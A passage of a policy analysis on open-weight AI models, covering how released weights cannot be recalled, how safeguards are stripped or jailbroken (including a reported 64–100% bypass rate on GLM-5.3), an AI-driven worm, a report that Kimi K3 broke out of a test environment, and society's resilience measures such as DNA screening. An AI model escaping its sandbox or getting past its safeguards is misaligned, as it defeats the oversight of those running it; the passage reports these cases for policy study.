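| Who has usage logs | Each holder, if anyone | The thief, if anyone | Possibly nobody |
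| Who can install a fix | Each holder | The thief | Nobody, so owners have to remove the software |
| How many copies exist | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps one at first | Unknown and possibly growing |

If someone steals a copy of a model, the developer can suspend its own service, but that would hurt paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. Police might seize the thief's computer without ever learning whether another copy exists. The thief also has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer may not know there is anything to recall.

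The best evidence on self-copying software is the University of Toronto's AI-driven worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worm, which ran on an open-weight model, spread to an average of about 20 machines in an isolated laboratory network of 33. No AI company could have stopped it by closing an account, because it did not use any company's service. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable. Owners of real networks can still stop such software by isolating machines, revoking credentials and patching flaws.

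An open-weight model can also get out of control even if nobody designed it to spread. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Outside a test, someone who gives the same model a long task on a home computer may have nothing monitoring it and may be asleep when it goes wrong.

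### How people alter released models

Removing a released model's safeguards takes little time or skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes how, in May 2026, the *Financial Times* removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered poison-related questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

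In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by this technique, and when NPR examined the subject in 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000. The creator of one popular tool told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so withdrawing the model later that day could have been too late.

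These counts show that altered models are easy to find, but they don't measure how much harm the models do. Many listings may be variants of the same few models, and one person can download a model many times. If 13 million downloads led to serious attempts at harm at a rate of one in a million, there would be 13 attempts; at one in a thousand, there would be 13,000. Nobody has the logs needed to tell which rate is closer to the truth. People also have good reasons to use altered models, such as security research or simulating a terrorist attack for police training.

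Evidence of misuse exists but is patchy. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. NPR's examples are more anecdotal. In one, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

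The most capable models have usually been closed, which gives defenders some time before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI calls this the preparation time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research organisation's findings, and AISI's analysis give these estimates:

| Source and date | Open models | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
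| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity ability, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI puts less weight on its simulated networks because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

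The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one test of exploiting browser flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone commonly produces a difference of about 10 (√(50 + 56)), so the test does not show that either model is better. By this measure, the gap was only about four months. But The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another leading open model, trailed the best US models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation.

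### The exposure window

Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of flaw that is common in hospital software, and hospitals need nine months to patch it. Let P be the time they need and G the gap before an open model can find the same flaw. If patching starts when the closed model appears, the hospitals are exposed for:

P − G = 9 − 4 = 5 months

With a gap of seven months, they would be exposed for two months. If they started two months late because they had no access to the closed model and nobody warned them, the five months would become seven.

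Most hospitals would be exposed for less than the full five months. If 900 hospitals patch at a steady rate of 100 a month, 500 are still vulnerable when the open model arrives, and the last finishes five months later. Adding up the time that each hospital is exposed gives:

500 × 5 / 2 = 1,250 hospital-months

If the open model arrived two months later, 300 hospitals would be exposed for up to three months, a total of 450 hospital-months. The delay would prevent almost two-thirds of the exposure. Finishing the patches in six months instead of nine, without the delay, would reduce the total to 300 hospital-months.

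The window could open earlier than this calculation suggests, because a closed model may exist inside a company for months before its release, and attackers may get past its safeguards or steal its weights. It could open later because attackers need time to learn how to use an open model and may need expensive hardware to run it. The hardware barrier may not last long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

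Patching can also create a shorter period of exposure, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded against all six versions the researchers tested, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, though setting up and running the whole project cost over $100,000. Similar attempts against Chrome failed. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, so the researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

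### What people can still do after release

Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model or restrict who downloads it. This works best in the first hours, before many people have copies. After that it mainly deters casual users. Removing only the altered versions achieves less, because someone can download the original and strip its safeguards in minutes. GitHub allows code that people could use to develop malware because it considers such code educational and useful to defenders. The creator of the tool behind the 3,500 altered models told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if hosting sites take altered models down.

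Cloud companies have more control over the largest models because few people can run them at home. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers, including Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists, can offer an open-weight model to its customers. These hosts can keep logs, filter requests and close accounts, much as a closed model's developer can, but only for their own customers. Those customers can move to a less careful host or buy their own hardware.

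Hosts do not yet seem to use this control very effectively. Ament and colleagues did not trigger the safeguards of any provider they used, including Z.ai. This is partly because a host that sees someone attacking a copy of Firefox cannot easily tell a criminal from a security researcher. The host could ask customers who do this work to identify themselves, which would probably deter some criminals but annoy many researchers.

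Warning likely targets does not require control over the model. Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3's weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. But a warning covers only flaws that someone has found and helps only organisations with staff who can act on it. Hospitals and small companies may also need help with repairs.

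### What has to happen before release

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and during that time it can still correct or withdraw the model. Moonshot has done something like this with Kimi K3, which it was offering before the planned release of the weights at the end of July. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. That is a substantial head start, though each flaw still has to be fixed and people have to install the fix before it protects them.

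A delay helps only if someone uses it to test the model and warn those at risk. The Manhattan Institute proposes that US developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, developers would be legally protected from competition-law claims when they cooperate on security. Defenders would know from a fixed schedule when to be ready, but it could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

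Export controls also have to apply before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. A government can require a licence before publication or restrict the chips that developers need for training, but it can do little once people in many countries have the file. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open models have spread worldwide.

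In October, China's government proposed export controls on models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models that rank among the world's top ten. Hosted services would be exempt (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The public consultation ended on 15 November. Chinese companies are among the main suppliers of open-weight models, so the final rules could matter more than anything the US does alone. Since the proposal, Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of theirs, though the companies may have had other reasons for these changes.

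In the US, developers might challenge a licensing requirement in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should still protect free speech. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for checking certain frontier models for cyber risks does not cover open-source models so far.

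Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive modification, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for its GPT-OSS models, and early research suggests that removing material about biological weapons can reduce harmful answers. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because removing a refusal does not supply the missing knowledge. But someone who has that knowledge can add it through documents or further training. Filtering is probably harder for cybersecurity, where attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, warned that a model that lacks the filtered knowledge might not recognise malicious use.

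### The dispute over open release

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers not to ban open-weight models. More than 70 companies backed it, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CBS News. The list had grown to 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI signed after the first version came out (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not sign but also opposes blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*). These companies therefore disagree mostly about which models are safe to publish and what developers should do before publishing them.

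The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and improve and which now supports most of the internet. They acknowledge that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also point out that closed models can fail or reach people who would misuse them.

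The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code and correct a faulty line, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that even experts struggle to interpret. Users also cannot patch away a model's ability to attack computers. But open weights allow outside researchers to do safety work that a hosted service would not permit, and AISI uses them for some of its own research.

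The best example of the value of open weights to defenders is Hugging Face's July investigation, in which the company turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help. Defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse, but a developer could license private copies to vetted defenders instead of releasing the weights to everyone. However, Hugging Face needed help over a weekend and might have waited days for a licence, and many smaller victims would never have applied for one in advance.

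Open models also protect their users from sudden withdrawal. If a hospital had built its referral system on a downloaded model, the system would have kept working through the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. The same permanence is dangerous when criminals have the model. Price also matters to both groups. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable.

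Critics of open release have good evidence that it makes dangerous abilities available without working safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The signatories have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft sells cloud computing.

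Neither side has shown whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works in AI risk management, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Both could be right, but about different defenders. A browser maker with weekly updates can use an open model to find flaws quickly, whereas a hospital with nine months of patching ahead mostly has to wait.

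This uncertainty is a reason for a developer to delay briefly before publishing a model that is much more capable than existing open ones in a dangerous field. The developer can still publish after waiting three months, but it cannot recall a model it released too early. GLM-5.3 is already public, however, so withholding an equally capable model would deprive users of some benefit and barely hinder an attacker.

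## Preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse

Hospitals, election officials, software maintainers and companies that sell DNA have no control over what an AI model can do, but they can reduce the harm it does. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation and want it to complement limits on the models themselves, because those limits weaken as training gets cheaper and safeguards fail.

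### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into three stages: someone uses AI in a dangerous way, this causes a first harm, and the first harm has wider consequences. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence blocks or weakens the first harm, and remedy limits the wider consequences.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details off its website. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can store false documents among the real ones, so a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't tell which to trust.

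The researchers apply the framework to three larger risks:

| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference; check that social media accounts belong to people | Teach voters about fakes; record where images come from | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Agree internationally to prosecute attackers; detect intruders sooner | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share warnings | Keep backup systems; practise repairs; compensate victims |
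| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval; audit decisions | Remove harmful systems from their roles; share incident reports |

In the election example, the first harm is that voters believe something false. Teaching them that any video could be fake may help, but it also lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Reliable records of where a video came from avoid this problem because they help people confirm which videos are real. Rerunning an election is a drastic remedy, though Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun votes for reasons unrelated to AI.

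Terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than governments do, so the threat of punishment is less likely to deter them. That makes defence and remedy more important. A hospital with its own generators can keep treating patients during an attack on the power grid, and a city that has practised restarting the grid can shorten the blackout.

The third example has no attacker. Companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better on average, until people can no longer check the decisions effectively. Requiring human approval helps less than it seems to if one person has to approve 400 decisions a day. Reversing the handover is also difficult, because an organisation can remove an AI decision-maker only if someone still knows how to do its job.

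AI keeps changing, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. Society identifies and assesses risks, chooses responses, carries them out, and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Resilience takes more than knowing about a danger, since society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

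### A simple model of harm

The framework corresponds to a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals try to break into a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the chance of success and remedy halves the damage, the result is:

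500 × 0.01 × $250,000 = $1.25 million

Three measures that are each only half effective would therefore cut the harm to one eighth.

This assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the others, which is often wrong. Deterrence, for example, mainly discourages the least capable attackers. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from amateurs, who succeed 1% of the time, and 100 come from professionals, who succeed 11% of the time, for a total of 9 + 11 = 20 successes. If a new law prevents 500 of the amateurs' attempts, 4 + 11 = 15 successes remain, so halving the number of attempts reduces the harm by only a quarter.

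Measures can also fail together, as when an attacker encrypts a hospital's backups along with its main systems. They can move the harm elsewhere, as when criminals who can't get into a large hospital attack a small clinic instead. But they can also deter attacks. A hospital with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom, so gangs have less reason to attack it.

The formula also hides differences between kinds of harm. A one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people has the same expected death toll as accidents that kill 1,000, but a health system can cope with the accidents.

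### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reported that most of these partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Cloudflare, whose network many websites depend on, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

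Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
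| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to maintainers without the outside review, so some of these may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of all the findings reported to them.

At the recent rate of repair, maintainers would need about four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites a dashboard total of 421 patches, apparently from late August. The total had reached 629 by 2 November, an increase of about three patches a day. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or concern flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix, and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches.

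Too few people can check and repair software. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Maintainers have to understand each report and write a fix that doesn't break other programs, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move faster. Business customers used Claude, through a separate Anthropic product, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

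A patch protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not measure how many have. A hospital may need to test an update with its medical equipment first, which leaves its systems exposed for longer.

Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's figures. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. He also found that Anthropic's public lists of findings did not match. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November he could count only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic withholds details until each disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference.

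The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data suspicious and objected to having to trust Anthropic without the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding in its ledger, so others can later check that it has not rewritten the finding. It also disclosed that it had counted many duplicates as separate reports, and has since removed them from the totals (Anthropic (2026), in *About this dashboard*). These steps help, but outsiders still cannot judge the tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed.

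In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On one test of exploiting browser flaws, defenders had lost almost all of their head start after about four months, when GLM-5.3 came out. Glasswing has helped defenders find flaws, but paying people to fix the known ones would probably now do more good than finding thousands more.

Organisations also need protection against flaws that nobody has patched. In September, NSA (2026) recommended immediate steps such as listing every device on a network, requiring a second login check and installing updates. It also advised dividing networks into sections and monitoring them continuously.

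### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still have to make it. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, so those companies have a chance to notice suspicious orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that companies that screen orders check the customer and compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then fill, delay or refuse the order. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening is a form of avoidance because it makes harmful use harder.

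Much of this screening has been voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, developed a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers. A company that runs these checks has to pay for them and may lose customers to one that skips them.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

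- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems with realistic attempts to get past them. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years.

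The policy's main gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. Homeland Security Newswire lists a *Science* article that describes the response from biosecurity experts as "tempered praise".

Congress could close the gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every gene synthesis company selling to US customers, along with audits and adversarial tests. That bill and a narrower House bill will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

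Screening in other countries matters because customers can order DNA from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares US policy with initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. She suggests that requiring screening for access to the US market could spread the practice without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. Companies without American customers would not have this incentive.

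Screening coverage is hard to state as one number. The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, so the share of companies that screen may matter more than their share of capacity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that more than 80% of providers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

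Suppose 80% of companies screen and 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. The chance that a randomly chosen company would catch it is:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

An attacker who tried three companies would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.72³) of finding one that filled the order. If the first company to catch the order reported it and the police stopped the attacker, that chance would fall to 28%. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as well as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which companies are bad at catching these orders.

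Screening will need to improve as AI does, because AI could design a harmful sequence that does not closely match anything in a database. NTI therefore wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

### Detecting outbreaks and protecting people

If a dangerous pathogen spreads, early detection can greatly reduce the harm. If infections double every four days, authorities who respond 12 days sooner face one eighth as many infections.

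Hospitals usually notice an outbreak only after people become ill and doctors order the right tests. Monitoring wastewater can reveal infections earlier, including those in people without symptoms, but an ordinary test detects only the pathogen it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads genetic material from everything in the sample, so it could reveal a pathogen nobody expected. It costs more and needs careful interpretation, because wastewater is full of harmless microbes. Officials would also have to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies warning the public, because debating this after a detection could use up the time gained.

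Good masks protect even against airborne pathogens that scientists have not yet identified. But governments tend to neglect stockpiles between emergencies. The US handed out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. In March 2020, officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Some of the masks sent out from the stockpile had rotted elastic.

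Reusable respirators could make a stockpile easier to maintain. If a hospital has 1,000 staff on duty each day and each uses two disposable masks, it would need 180,000 masks for 90 days. It could instead store perhaps 3,000 reusable respirators, enough for all its shifts, plus spare filters. Staff would need to practise fitting and cleaning them.

### Who pays

Everyone benefits from safer software and early warning of outbreaks, so each company has a reason to let others pay for them. Governments can fund this work through grants. In 2024 the UK announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that funding for resilience had increased since January 2025 but called these efforts preliminary. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

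Developers have also promised money. Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund in 2024. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion across health research and technical measures for AI resilience, without announcing the split. A large commitment may take years to become useful spending, so outsiders need a way to check the results. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends an existing framework for measuring society's preparedness so that it also covers companies' contributions.

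Businesses will pay for some protection themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed the Lightwell project with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Since June, the project has fixed over 400 vulnerabilities in widely used Java software. Its early adopters include large banks, and its premium service fixes older versions that customers still use. This approach works where customers can pay, but a volunteer project that many small charities rely on may attract no sponsor.

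Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $500 million in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is at most $5 million. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them.

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules are due to let people claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including AI systems, without proving negligence. The rules exempt free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. In the US, a White House task force made recommendations in November on liability for cyberattacks, according to a policy update listed by Newsroom America.

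Insurance can spread the cost of harm from AI, and insurers can charge careful companies less. AI is difficult to insure because many customers may depend on the same model. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If one model failure would affect them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. For the largest risks, governments could require developers to share losses. US nuclear plant operators must do this after a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion.

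### Whether resilience should come first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic AI risks. Because experts disagree so strongly about the future of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help in many possible futures. They also expect AI to spread through society over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. They argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

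They also point out that a model often can't distinguish harmful use from ordinary work. An email asking someone to log in to an account may be phishing or a genuine reminder. An email provider that sees where the message came from and where its link leads is more likely to spot the difference.

Critics reply that society cannot recover from everything. It can repair a power grid, but it cannot bring back people killed in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could become permanent before institutions respond. Supporters can answer that resilience includes measures taken beforehand, such as DNA screening. That answer is good for foreseen threats but weaker for unexpected ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies preparing for unknown incidents as a challenge.

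The argument from slow adoption also has a weakness, because the same obstacles slow defenders. The US policy on DNA orders came 15 months after its deadline and will not be fully in force for almost another year, while recent open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four to seven months.

Attackers face obstacles too, especially in biology. Homeland Security Newswire lists an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory study, which found that AI models frequently gave novices incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so defenders shouldn't assume this obstacle will last.

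Relying on resilience could also excuse careless releases. Suppose waiting three months would cost a developer $20 million, while releasing its model immediately would force 5,000 hospitals to spend $30,000 each on urgent repairs. Waiting would save society $130 million overall, but the developer would have no financial reason to wait because the hospitals would pay the $150 million. A developer could also point to the hospitals' preparations as evidence that its model was safe to release.

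Supporters can reply that this is a reason to charge developers, not to leave hospitals unprepared. A government could require developers to contribute to repairs or release their most capable models in stages, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Until one does, the objection has force. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The proposal is sensible, and some DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, but DNA companies, rather than AI developers, would pay most of the cost.

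The best balance between building resilience and restricting capabilities depends on whether people can undo the harm and how quickly it would spread. Putting resilience first makes sense for scams and most software failures, where people can repair much of the damage and learn from it. For engineered pandemics, governments have a stronger case for also restricting dangerous capabilities, because adapting after the first one would be too late.

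### What would count as evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They can't be tested by counting training courses or stockpiled masks, because those counts don't show whether people could cope with a real emergency.

Some measures can be tested in randomised trials. A government could choose 100 of 200 hospitals at random to get help with security updates, then compare how long each group takes to install them. It should not rely only on the number of successful attacks. If 2% of hospitals normally suffer one each year and the help halves that risk, the expected result in a year is one attack among the hospitals that got help and two among the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce.

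For biology, testers could place disguised orders with DNA synthesis companies, using sequences that should trigger an alert but cannot cause harm. They should measure how many orders the companies catch and how quickly a report reaches someone who can act. Researchers could add a harmless genetic marker to wastewater without telling the monitoring team, then time the response. A hospital could open a few boxes from its mask stockpile and ask staff to wear the masks for a shift.

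A hospital can also test its recovery plan by restoring a copy of its patient records from backup, on separate computers, while staff use the paper procedure. If the plan calls for recovery within four hours but restoring the copy takes three days, the hospital learns this without losing any records. It should then fix the problem and run the test again, preferably with different staff and without telling them the date.
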